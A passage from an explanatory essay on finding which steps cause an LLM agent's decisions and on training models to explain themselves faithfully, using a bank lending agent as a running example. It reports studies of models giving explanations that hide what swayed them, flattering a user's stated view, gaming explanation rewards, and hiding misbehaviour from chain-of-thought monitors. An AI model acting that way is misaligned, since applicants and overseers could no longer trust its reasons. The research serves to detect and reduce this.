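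I think the commitment rule is also sensitive to small amounts of randomness. In Shah's refund example, issuing the refund follows mechanically from the decision, so the rule selects the decision. In Mahale's chain, the rule selects the last step because it is only 90% predictable. If it were fully predictable (q = 1), the rule would select the retrieval. A bank could also change which step the rule selects by paying for more reruns, because the recommendation's effect is only −0.05 on the run described above. With 20 reruns, an engineer often couldn't distinguish that effect from zero, and the rule would then select the retrieval.

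Another approach, *CausalFlow* (2026), has a language model propose a few small corrections to a step, then reruns everything after it. The step counts as responsible if a correction changes the final outcome. This is closer to what an engineer wants when looking for something to fix, but a good correction late in a run might make up for an earlier mistake. For example, if the lending agent retrieves the wrong person's record, a corrected final step that compares the dates of birth could prevent the refusal. The final step would then count as responsible, although the wrong record came from the retrieval.

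The rerun may also succeed by luck. *ReplayRCA* (2026) reports that on one dataset of failed runs, rerunning the agent without guidance repaired 6.90% of the failures. It therefore scores a repair by the difference between two success rates, to separate the effect of the correction from that of another attempt.

### When a step works against itself

After separating direct from mediated effects, an engineer may want to report how much of a step's influence passed through later steps. The obvious measure is the mediated effect divided by the total effect, ignoring signs. This works for the retrieval in the first run, where the share is 0.25/0.50, or one half.

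It breaks down when the two effects have opposite signs. Suppose the agent may retrieve a savings statement showing a large balance. The balance supports approval directly, but it also tends to make a later check flag the money as suspicious. This time the score measures support for approval, with 1 for retrieving the statement, 1 for raising the flag, and 0 otherwise:

score = 0.2 × statement − 0.8 × flag

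The flag matches the statement when u is below 0.9. In the actual run, the agent retrieved the statement and raised the flag, so the score was −0.6.

The engineer resamples the retrieval and keeps the original u. Half the time there is no statement and no flag, and the score is 0. The average score is −0.3, so the total effect is +0.30. If she holds the flag fixed, the average score is 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7, and the direct effect is −0.10. The mediated effect is therefore 0.30 − (−0.10) = +0.40, and the mediated share is 0.40/0.30, or 4/3.

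A share of 133% makes no sense, and the problem gets worse as the two effects come closer to cancelling. If the weights were 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 0.2 and 0.8, the share would be 300%. A step that acts *only* through later steps has a share of exactly 100%, so ranking by share would put the savings statement above it, even though part of the statement's influence is direct.

Statisticians have known about this problem for decades and call it inconsistent mediation. *manymome*, an R package, computes the mediated share only if all the effects have the same sign. Mahale had nevertheless planned to rank steps by this share in an experiment, and registered the plan publicly before noticing the mistake. The amended plan leaves the share undefined whenever the direct and total effects have opposite signs or the direct effect is larger than the total. It also requires a count of the steps excluded.

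Capping the share at 1 would hide the problem by making the savings statement look like a step that acts only through the flag. Reporting the two effects separately is more informative because the engineer learns that the statement helped a little on its own but did more harm through the flag. She might then examine the check and leave the retrieval alone.

### Why it is hard to keep the randomness fixed

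Keeping the original randomness in Mahale's chain means reusing one number. But a language model makes a random draw for every token, and a single agent step may contain hundreds of tokens.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* that setting the same random seed is not enough, because an edit can change the number of tokens and shift later random draws to different positions in the text. They store the random number generator's state for each position and reuse it. In their example, a model wrote that its favourite colour was blue, the colour of the sea. When they changed "blue" to "purple" and let the model continue as usual, it thanked the user for asking. When they reused the original draws, it continued that purple was the colour of lavender.

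Even when the random draws in the two runs are matched, the same number can select a different word. Suppose the next word is "decline", "refer" or "refuse", with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 in the original run and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 after an edit. One kind of sampler lays the words end to end on a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and chooses the word where the random number lands. "Refer" covers 0.1 to 0.6 in the original run and 0.3 to 0.8 after the edit. A draw of 0.2 therefore gives "refer" in the original run and "decline" after the edit, even though "refer" is still as likely. The two runs choose the same word for 60% of draws.

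The best possible rate here is 80%. In general, it is the sum, over all words, of the smaller of each word's two probabilities. Maximal coupling achieves this rate by comparing both sets of probabilities when choosing each word, which requires an extra pass through the model at every step. With a vocabulary of 32 words and a modest difference between the probabilities, Mahale found that maximal coupling gave the same word 82% of the time and the simpler sampler 41%. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the simpler sampler's rate fell as low as 0.44% in one test, while maximal coupling stayed at 82%. These tests used artificial probabilities, and Mahale has not tried the method on a language model.

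The choice of sampler also affects the meaning of the counterfactual. Two samplers can give every word the same probability and still respond differently to an edit, so two agents with identical behaviour on average could yield different answers about which step caused one applicant's refusal. Chatzi and colleagues chose a sampler with a sensible property: it tends to keep the original word unless the edit makes another word relatively more likely. But the relevant sampler for a particular agent is the one that made the decision, so the engineer has to know which it was.

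If nobody saved the random draws, an investigator can try to reconstruct them. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) presents a method for inferring possible draws from the text a model produced. But many sets of draws would have produced the same text, and the method assumes a particular sampler. Saving the draws when the agent runs is much simpler.

The calculations that produce the probabilities can also vary between runs. At a temperature of zero, a model always takes the most probable token, so identical prompts should give identical answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which Qwen3-235B was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens,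 New York" and eight as "New York City".

The cause was that servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order in which numbers are added. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a different order can give a slightly different total. An applicant's result could therefore depend, very slightly, on how many other people were using the server at the time. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can be enough to change which one ranks first, and every later token is then based on different text.

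Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The change slowed the server. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, although the researchers had put little work into making the new code faster. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same approach to SGLang, another program for serving language models. Identical output isn't guaranteed across different hardware or software versions, so a bank that upgrades its servers may lose the ability to replay old decisions exactly.

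A bank that rents a model from another company usually can't make such changes, but it can measure how much replays vary by rerunning an unaltered run and counting how often the agent takes the same actions. *Causal Agent Replay* reports this match rate instead of assuming that replay is exact. Mahale would also not report any effect smaller than the variation in unaltered replays.

The agent's surroundings also have to stay the same. If the credit bureau has updated the applicant's record since the refusal, a replay that contacts the bureau isn't comparable with the original run. If the agent can transfer money, replaying a step may transfer it again. Shah avoided both problems with simulated tools. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that any claim about which part of an agent's history caused its behaviour needs a replay from a frozen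 copy of the whole state, with only that part changed. It also criticizes existing methods that rerun agents for lacking measured evidence that their replays are accurate.

Mahale planned to test these measures on a live system that makes regulated decisions, but the experiment has not taken place because no suitable system was available. It would have checked whether the figures monitoring tools commonly display, such as how long a step took or how much text it produced, identify the steps with the largest causal effects. Mahale predicted that they mostly would not. It remains unknown how often important steps score zero on real agents.

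## The view that models should be trained to explain themselves

An engineer who replays a refused application may find that the postcode decided it, but the agent's next letter will still give low income as the reason. The bank would have to test every decision to know which letters to believe. Supporters of training would instead run the tests on thousands of decisions before deployment, then adjust the model until its explanations named the causes that the tests had found. If this worked, every applicant would get an accurate letter straight away.

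The bank could first try asking for better letters. But a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, as Cheah and colleagues point out, so whatever makes the agent cite income is still there. To measure how much prompting helps, Hase and Potts planted hints in exam questions and scored Qwen3-235B on whether a reader of its chain of thought could tell which answers the hints had swayed. They tried four prompts, including one that asked for an exhaustive account of the reasoning. The best prompt described the test to the model and raised the score by 11 points, whereas training raised it by 36.

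Ordinary training doesn't solve the problem either, and may make it worse. Companies improve models with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes the model more likely to produce the kind that scored well. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, this can make models rely more on hints without a matching increase in how often they disclose using them. When the score depends only on the answer, training doesn't reward a model for disclosing where the answer came from.

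Training for faithfulness needs a different score, which human annotators can't easily supply. The right letter depends on how this model used this form, and annotators can't see that. A counterfactual test can supply the score automatically, because it shows whether a factor changed the decision. It can also be cheap. Hase and Potts describe a small version of their experiment that takes two and a half hours and costs about $6.

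### Training the answer to follow the reasoning

An early method addressed the problem that a model can write out its reasoning and then answer without using it. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) gave models reasoning that belonged to a slightly different question. For example, when the question was whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, the substituted reasoning explained how much Poseidon has in common with Neptune. GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when given such altered reasoning.

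Their remedy, FRODO, uses two small models. The first learns to write good reasoning from pairs of examples, one correct and one incorrect, both written by a larger language model. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

L = −log σ(f(r_w, x) − f(r_l, x))

Here x is the question, r_w the correct reasoning and r_l the incorrect reasoning. The function f is the model's implicit score for each piece of reasoning, and σ turns the difference between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the score for the correct reasoning rises relative to the score for the incorrect reasoning.

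The second model reads the question and the reasoning, and gives the answer. Its training combines three losses:

- −log P(y_w | x, r_w), which teaches it to give the right answer y_w after correct reasoning
- −log P(y_l | x, r_l), which teaches it to give the *wrong* answer y_l after reasoning that leads there
- a margin loss, which penalises it unless the right answer scores clearly higher after the correct reasoning than after the incorrect reasoning

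The second of these losses looks perverse, but it prevents a shortcut. The question is identical in both cases and the required answers differ, so the model can't succeed by answering from the question alone. A lending agent trained this way would see one form with an argument for refusal and again with an argument for approval, and would learn to follow whichever argument it got. (The paper prints the margin loss with a plus sign where its stated aim needs a minus, presumably by mistake.)

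FRODO's gains were modest. It was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than standard fine-tuning and 4.5% better at changing its answer when the reasoning changed. It did 2.6% better on datasets it was not trained on.

FRODO makes the answer depend on the text, but its training doesn't check what influenced the text. If the postcode leads the first model to write that an applicant needs £34,000 a year, the second will refuse her on that basis. Cheah and colleagues object that such methods train models towards correct answers supplied from outside, whereas a faithful explanation has to match the model's own behaviour. They make the same criticism of MARIO, which rewards explanations that help an outside judge guess the correct label. A model would earn no reward from that judge for reporting that it had followed a misleading hint.

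### Training on constructed explanations

To get the target from the model's own behaviour, one can blank out each word of a text and see how much the model's answer depends on it. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, score the influence of a word w as

I(w | x) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x with w blanked out)

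where ŷ is the model's original answer. If the model labels "I hate waking up early" as negative, and the probability of that label falls most when "hate" disappears, then "hate" becomes the target explanation. The researchers write it in three styles: naming the word, returning the sentence with the word blacked out, and replacing the word so that the label should flip ("I love waking up early").

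They claim only that these explanations score better than what the model writes unaided, not that the explanations are truly faithful. On tweets, blanking out the constructed word changed the smaller model's answer 34% of the time, compared with 12% for words the model picked itself. So for most tweets, even the most influential word didn't decide the answer on its own, and a one-word explanation can't be complete.

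The researchers trained two sizes of Tulu-2, an older open model, on 50,000 constructed explanations. They mixed in 10,000 of the examples that had originally taught the model to follow instructions, to preserve that ability. They tested both sizes on tweets, pairs of sentences and news headlines. The share of faithful explanations rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of two model sizes, three tasks and three explanation styles. The larger model's success rate at editing tweets to flip its own label rose from 30% to 60%. Training on the correct labels instead of explanations usually made little difference or made the results worse, so the gains came from the explanations.

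Some of the improvement carried over to new situations. A model that had learned to name the decisive word also got better at blacking it out and at editing it, although those tasks require writing a sentence instead of a single word. Training on tweets also improved word naming by 7 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4 on headlines. Training on blacking out or editing did not reliably transfer to new tasks. Doi and colleagues considered whether the models had merely learned tricks that suit the test. They found that a model trained on tweets named words like "not" and "hate" in tweets but "Iraq" and "Google" in headlines. This is only weak evidence against a trick, since a model that always named the word most typical of the label would produce similar lists.

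A bigger worry is that Doi and colleagues' own figures show several large drops in classification accuracy after the training, although they report no significant drop. After the larger model was trained to name words, its accuracy on headlines fell from 81.5% to 59.7%. A bank could hardly accept that in exchange for better letters. The lower accuracy also makes the faithfulness scores harder to interpret, because a model that has become less sure of its answers may change them more readily when any word is removed.

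### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the model

Blanking out words can produce a training target for a one-word explanation, but not for a paragraph of reasoning. In Counterfactual Simulation Training, Hase and Potts judge the paragraph by whether it helps a simulator predict what the model does on another input.

Suppose the applicant's form contains an extra line saying that the branch manager thinks the bank should refuse. The agent refuses with the line and approves without it. The simulator, another language model, reads the form with the line, the agent's reasoning and its refusal, then predicts the decision on the form without the line. If the agent attributes its refusal to low income, the simulator will wrongly predict another refusal. If the agent says it is deferring to the manager, the simulator will correctly predict an approval. The explanation also fails if the agent claims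 to be following the manager but would have refused anyway, because the simulator will then wrongly predict an approval.

When the reasoning fails, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it to state the influence openly, with up to ten attempts until the simulator gets the prediction right. The rewritten reasoning becomes an example to imitate and the original becomes one to avoid. The loss for such a pair is

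L = −R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − λR log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x) + ε)

The first term makes the model more likely to produce the good reasoning r⁺ and its answer y⁺, and the second makes it less likely to produce the bad reasoning r⁻ and its answer y⁻. The researchers set λ to 0.4, so the second term counts for less. The tiny number ε prevents the logarithm of zero. The weight R rises to 5 when the simulator was right with the reasoning but wrong with the answer alone, or the reverse. After each round of training, the researchers collect new answers and reasoning from the updated model and repeat the process, for up to six rounds.

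They report the results as a G-mean:

G-mean = √(share of swayed answers the simulator catches × share of unswayed answers it clears)

A model that never mentioned hints, or one that cited a hint every time, would have a G-mean close to zero. Training raised the G-mean of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On sentence pairs, the simulator caught 12% of the swayed answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. The model's accuracy usually fell by only a point or two.

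In one test question, a woman who had eaten her husband's last doughnut asked whether this was morally unacceptable. The researchers added a line in which she says she thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model noted this but said it agreed because eating the doughnut was a minor matter. It didn't admit that her opinion had swayed it. After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, but that it would adjust its answer to match her view. It then answered no. The training is meant to make a model say when it is flattering its user, but not to stop it from doing so.

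Turpin, Arditi and colleagues had proposed a similar method, verbalization fine-tuning, in 2025. As Hase and Potts describe it, this method also has a language model rewrite reasoning that leaves out a hint and then trains the model on the rewritten text, but it doesn't check the text against a simulator's predictions. In a direct comparison on exam questions, verbalization fine-tuning raised the G-mean by 5 points and Counterfactual Simulation Training raised it by 27. Hase and Potts ran this comparison themselves, so an independent repetition would be useful.

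The improvement also reached situations that the training had not covered:

- New hints: the researchers trained on six kinds of hint and tested on six others. On the unfamiliar hints, gpt-oss-120b reached a G-mean of 81%.
- New subjects: a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, trained on general exam questions and went from 25% to 72% on questions from medical board exams.
- Larger models: Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters both started at about 35% on unfamiliar hints, and ended at 61% and 70%. The largest was not clearly better than one with 30 billion.

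It helped much less with hints that argue *against* an answer, such as a comment in the question marking one option as incorrect. The model learned to report these perfectly on the training questions, but on new questions its G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%. Hase and Potts suspect that negation is the difficulty. If so, this weak result may not apply to a postcode that counts against an applicant, but a bank would want to test this before relying on the method.

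The method also struggled when the altered question could differ from the original in any way. For these tests, a language model wrote related questions, for example by changing "most" to "least". The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets this gain came from changes in the model's answers, not its reasoning. Training on hints didn't help with these questions, nor did training on these questions help with hints. In another experiment, the hint appeared only in the second question, so the model had to guess in advance which hint to write about. An explanation can hardly cover every question that someone might ask later, but it can still name an influence that is present in the input, such as the manager's note on the form.

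### Rewarding mention only when there was influence

Cheah and colleagues use no simulator. They reward an explanation directly when it mentions a factor that changed the decision, or leaves out a factor that didn't. Writing I for influence and M for mention, each 1 or 0, the reward is

r = 1 if M = I, otherwise 0

This is a version of Phi-CCT, the correlation between influence and mention, that works for a single explanation.

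One training step can use the form with the manager's note. The agent approves the original form and refuses the copy with the note, so I = 1. The program opens a new session containing the form with the note and the refusal already filled in, and has the model write 16 explanations. It then searches each explanation for the manager's opinion. If 4 mention it, those 4 get a reward of 1 and the other 12 get 0. The update uses only the words of the explanations.

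The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, compares each explanation with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each of the 4 explanations that mention the manager has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each of the other 12 has an advantage of −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. The update makes the wording of the 4 more likely and the wording of the 12 less likely. If the note had made no difference to the decision, I would be 0, the 12 would get the reward instead, and the update would make their wording more likely and the wording of the 4 less likely.

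If all 16 explanations get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. This is a problem for a model that almost never admits an influence. If it mentions the manager in 1 explanation out of 100, a group of 16 will contain no mention 85% of the time. Rewriting avoids this by supplying the missing admission. When Hase and Potts compared the two approaches, rewriting reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning with the same reward took more than ten hours. Reinforcement learning also levelled off at about 67% on unfamiliar hints.

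The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and the insertions were either single words or hints such as a teacher's opinion. Half of the insertions changed the decision, so a model that always or never mentioned them would receive only half the available reward. The experiment trained each model on 6,000 examples of one kind of insertion and tested it on both kinds. The scores are Phi-CCT values on new questions from the training datasets, with margins of error of about 0.04 or less.

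| Training | Llama, inserted words | Qwen, inserted words | Llama, hints | Qwen, hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 0.210 | 0.038 | 0.058 |
| On inserted words | 0.536 | 0.404 | 0.057 | 0.069 |
| On hints | 0.178 | 0.208 | 0.664 | 0.607 |

The models clearly learned what they practised. The relation between how much a hint influenced an answer and whether the model mentioned it went from almost none to fairly strong. This improvement partly carried over to two datasets not used in training, where Qwen scored 0.691 and Llama 0.246. For inserted words, the scores on those datasets were only 0.070 and 0.093, so Cheah and colleagues overstate the result when they call this kind of transfer consistent.

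Training on one kind of insertion hardly helped with the other, except that Llama scored 0.178 on inserted words after training on hints. The paper's text reverses the direction, describing this result as transfer from inserted words to hints. It suggests that the model learned an abstract rule about disclosure, because random adverbs have nothing in common with a teacher's opinion. But in the table of results, training on inserted words only raised Llama's score on hints from 0.038 to 0.057. If the table is right, the transfer described in the text did not occur.

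The researchers also tried plain fine-tuning, which taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The paper's text reports the same hint scores for fine-tuning as for reinforcement learning, 0.664 and 0.607, but its tables match those scores only for reinforcement learning. For fine-tuning, the table gives Qwen 0.592 on hints and 0.552 on inserted words. Llama's rows appear to be swapped, so its figures are hard to use. Qwen's scores show that a model can learn to detect an influence when asked directly. But the fine-tuned models still failed to mention the influence in their ordinary explanations, and often wrote that the word had not affected them, so a bank that wants honest letters would have to train its model on writing the letters themselves.

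### Outdated labels, short letters and missed paraphrases

The training changes the same network that makes the decisions, but Cheah and colleagues identified the influential insertions only once, before training. Partway through, the manager's note might no longer affect the agent's decision, but training would still reward the letter for mentioning it. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that some of the gain may come from decisions drifting towards the old labels instead of from better disclosure. They are also unclear about whether the final test used the trained model's decisions or the original ones, since they describe it both ways. If it used the original ones, the score of 0.664 measures how well the new explanations reflect how the original model decided.

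This objection concerns one way of running the training more than the idea itself. Hase and Potts retest the model's decisions before every round. They also mix in the model's own answers to the unhinted questions, to keep those answers stable while the reasoning changes. As a check, they had a simulator predict from the answers alone. Its score on hints stayed about the same throughout, which suggests that the improvement came from the reasoning. This approach takes extra computation in each round.

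Another complaint is that the explanations got shorter, especially when they left the insertion out. Saying little is safe under this reward because a brief letter is unlikely to mention a harmless factor by accident. But an applicant may need the detail, and Cheah and colleagues accept that short explanations could leave out context that people need for oversight. Training doesn't have to shorten explanations. In Hase and Potts's experiments, reinforcement learning lengthened the reasoning from an average of 137 words to 187, and rewriting left it almost unchanged at 133.

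The word search that Cheah and colleagues use to detect mentions causes more trouble, because during training the model gets no reward when the search misses a paraphrase. Training therefore rewards copying the exact word, whether or not this makes the explanation clearer.

The opposite error, rewarding an explanation that doesn't account for the answer, is worse. In one example, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and the model has to choose what Remy will want to do next. When the researchers inserted "tutorially" into the option about giving organised directions, Llama switched from that option to the one about making sure the directions were accurate. After training, its explanation was that Remy would carry on "without worrying about making sure they are accurate or organized in a tutorially fashion". This contradicts the answer and doesn't say that the inserted word affected it,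 but the explanation received the full reward because it contains "tutorially". The researchers checked that models weren't copying long stretches of the prompt, but that check can't catch a single copied word.

A language model could judge the mentions instead, but the judge Zaman and Srivastava used was wrong about most of the mentions it reported. The simulator answers this objection better because a stray "tutorially" wouldn't help it predict what the model does without the word, so the explanation has to convey the influence in a form that a reader can use.

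### Whether the reward teaches models to please the grader

A model rewarded for its explanations may learn to write whatever the grader scores highly. This matters most for the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that reasoning text is worth monitoring because it may contain things that a model's outputs "are explicitly rewarded against displaying", such as an intent to misbehave. A developer might penalise the lending agent whenever its reasoning mentions a plan to skip the affordability check. The agent could then avoid the penalty by doing the check or by skipping it without mentioning the plan, and a grader that reads only the reasoning couldn't tell which it had done.

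OpenAI therefore tries to keep this pressure off the reasoning. Its *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* reports that the company avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning and treats any grading of the chain of thought as an accident to fix. A limited amount of grading had still occurred, affecting some released models. The company corrected the training and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with the analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at the scale of current leading models does not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully.

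These results are reassuring about small accidents and ordinary training, but less informative about Counterfactual Simulation Training, which deliberately grades the chain of thought in every round.

Its defenders can reply that penalising a bad thought gives the model an incentive to hide it, whereas Hase and Potts reward the model for revealing what influenced it, whether or not it should have. The grader can also compare the explanation with what the model did when the hint was absent. If the applicant would have got the loan without the manager's note, the grader can reject an explanation that cites low income, however well written it is. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) likewise proposes using causal attribution to reduce reward hacking in explanations.

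This is a good reply for the factors that the training tests, but the model still has no incentive to be candid about a factor that nobody thought to vary. The reward can also encourage the model to follow hints, as well as to admit following them. This is because Hase and Potts give extra weight to reasoning that corrects the simulator, and such cases arise mostly when a hint has changed the answer. They found that a weight of 5 kept how often hints influenced answers roughly constant in large enough models, but that a higher weight could increase it. If a bank set this weight too high, its agent could admit to following the manager's note more often because it was following the note more often.

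A more cautious approach would be to train only the letters and leave the chain of thought ungraded. The method of Cheah and colleagues suits this, because the model writes its explanation after the decision and the reward applies only to that explanation. But the same network writes both texts, so habits learned in the letters might spread to the reasoning. Cheah and colleagues did not study how their training changed the models' reasoning. A bank could check for this by planting the same hints before and after training and comparing how often the model mentions them in its ungraded reasoning.

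## Whether a trained model reports its own causes or a learned pattern

After training of the kind that Cheah and colleagues or Hase and Potts describe, the lending agent's letters might begin to cite the postcode whenever it decided the case. The agent may have learned to draw on the part of its own processing that led to the refusal. Or it may only have learned from the training examples that agents like it tend to refuse people from district A, and be using that rule to write its letters. A bank employee who had read the test results could write the same letters without knowing anything else about the agent.

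For ordinary applications, the letters would be identical either way, and applicants would have no reason to care how the agent produced them. But suppose a later update makes the agent react to surnames instead of district A. An agent that consults its own processing might report the change at once, whereas one that relies on the learned pattern would keep citing the postcode until somebody retrained it. The bank would also like to trust letters about factors it never tested, but it would have no reason to if the agent had only learned a pattern from the tested factors.

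### Comparing a model with an outsider

Reading a model's explanations isn't enough to tell whether it is reporting its own causes or a learned pattern, but a comparison can help. Researchers train a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour, then ask both to predict what the first will do in new cases. The second model can learn any pattern in the examples but has no access to the first model's processing. If the first model predicts better, it probably has privileged access. Mayne and colleagues found only a small advantage of this kind in models with no special training.

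In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran the comparison on models' predictions of their own behaviour. For example, they might ask a model whether the next number it would write after "1, 4, 6" is odd or even. Because the question asks for a property of the answer, the model can't simply continue the sequence. The researchers also didn't let it write out any reasoning.

Before training on their own behaviour, models predicted it about as accurately as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised GPT-4o's accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. When the researchers trained GPT-4o to predict Llama 70B's behaviour, it was 17 percentage points less accurate than Llama 70B was at predicting itself, although GPT-4o is generally the more capable model. In another experiment, they changed how a model behaved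 without training it on any predictions about the new behaviour, and its predictions followed the change. A fixed pattern wouldn't produce this result, which is what the bank would want after an update.

The ability didn't extend to properties of long outputs such as stories, and the training didn't help with related tasks such as coordinating with copies of the same model. Binder and colleagues also suggest a mechanism that requires little self-knowledge, in which the model silently works out its answer and then checks a property of it, such as whether a number is even. A lending agent could predict its own refusal this way without having any information about what caused it.

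Other comparisons have had mixed results. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared 21 open models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities the models assigned to the text. They found no privileged access after controlling for similarity between the models. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own behaviour, even without training for it, but that performance does not transfer straightforwardly from one task to another. Good performance on one task is therefore weak evidence of good performance on another.

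The outside predictor can be much simpler than a language model. Li Ji-An and colleagues computed a number from Llama 3.1 8B's activations for each of many sentences and sorted the sentences into two groups by that number. Llama could sort new sentences correctly after seeing some examples, which suggested that it had access to its own activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a basic classifier did as well or better using only the representations of the input words, before Llama had processed them. In one version of the task, the number tracked whether a sentence described something unethical. When they scrambled the ethical labels used to define that number, Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always guessing the more common group. Llama had probably been sorting sentences by their meaning, which anyone could do by reading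 them.

### Training a model on interventions inside itself

Predicting an answer is easier than explaining what produced it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer three kinds of question about a target model's internal workings:

- What does a given direction in activation space respond to? If it is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names". The correct answers came from Neuronpedia, a public collection of labels for such directions. The researchers fed each direction to the explaining model as if it were a word.
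- What would happen if someone replaced certain activations? The target completes "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers swap in activations from "Rome is the capital of". They record whether the answer changes and what it becomes.
- What would happen if a hint disappeared from the input? The target answers an exam question that ends with "Hint: The answer is B", and the researchers run it again without the hint.

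The answers about replaced activations and missing hints come from interventions, so they are causal. The Neuronpedia labels describe only which texts activate a direction, and they are noisy. One label linked a direction to technical computing terms, while the trained model's answer correctly linked it to phrases of contrast such as "rather than".

The target model stays fixed, so "explaining itself" means that a trained copy explains the untrained original. For each of the two kinds of intervention, the table shows how often the explaining model correctly predicted both whether the answer would change and what it would be.

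| Intervention | Target | Trained copy of the target | Other model, trained | Target, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace activations | Qwen3 8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Replace activations | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Remove the hint | Qwen3 8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Remove the hint | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

Qwen and Llama each explained themselves better than the other model could as an outsider. The gap between the trained models and their untrained versions was even larger. Before training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time, but removing it changed the answer to two-thirds of the test questions. Training on about 12,600 questions was enough to correct this.

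Llama also needed less data to learn to explain itself than Qwen needed to learn to explain Llama. For the questions about directions, Li and colleagues trained each model on 1,024 examples per layer, or 0.8% of those available. With that data, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%. The correct answers used in training come from interventions, so needing fewer examples lowers the cost of running them.

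But a close relative can explain a model as well as the model can explain itself. On descriptions of Llama 3.1 8B's directions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 and its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 77.0. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 74.1 at best, and Qwen scored 70.3. When the target was Gemma 2 9B, the version trained to follow instructions scored 57, compared with 43 for Gemma 2 9B itself. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to how similar the explaining model's activations are to the target's. If so, the advantage need not involve a model examining itself. Llama may do well because it already uses these directions in its own processing, while Qwen has to learn what they mean.

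The experiment on replaced activations raises a similar doubt. The researchers retrained Qwen to make the same predictions without seeing the swapped-in activations. Its score fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, and stayed above the 54.1% that Llama achieved *with* the activations. Most of Qwen's success therefore didn't depend on reading the activations that caused the change. Part of it may be guesswork, since the prompts listed the possible answers. Qwen's lead over Llama probably comes more from processing the same text through almost the same parameters as the target.

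Simulation can explain the hint results just as simply. A copy of Qwen can read the exam question, ignore the hint, work out how Qwen would answer, and report that answer. Simulation is more useful here than in Binder and colleagues' experiment because the model is asked about an altered input. If the lending agent could reliably simulate its decision on the same form with a district B postcode, it would know that the postcode had decided the case, which is all a causal explanation requires. It would still have to think of trying the postcode, whereas in Li and colleagues' experiment the prompt always names the factor to remove.

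Li and colleagues advise checking these explanations against more rigorous methods, such as explicit counterfactual experiments, when the stakes are high.

### Reporting the weights behind a choice

A refusal may depend on several factors at once, and the bank would like to know how much each one counted. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report this. They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chooses between flats that differ in five ways, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights ω between −100 and 100. The character picks whichever option o has the higher score:

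score(o) = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅

Here o₁ to o₅ are the option's values for the five attributes, on a common scale. With random weights, Macbeth is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, but never showed them the weights. They had each model make 50 new choices per character and used those choices to estimate the weights it was using. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87, so the training had worked. The researchers also asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute, in separate sessions that didn't include their choices. The table shows how well the reported weights correlated with those the models used.

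| Preferences and training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random preferences, original model guessing | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random preferences, model that learned them | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random preferences, after training to report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Model's own preferences, before training to report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Model's own preferences, after training to report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

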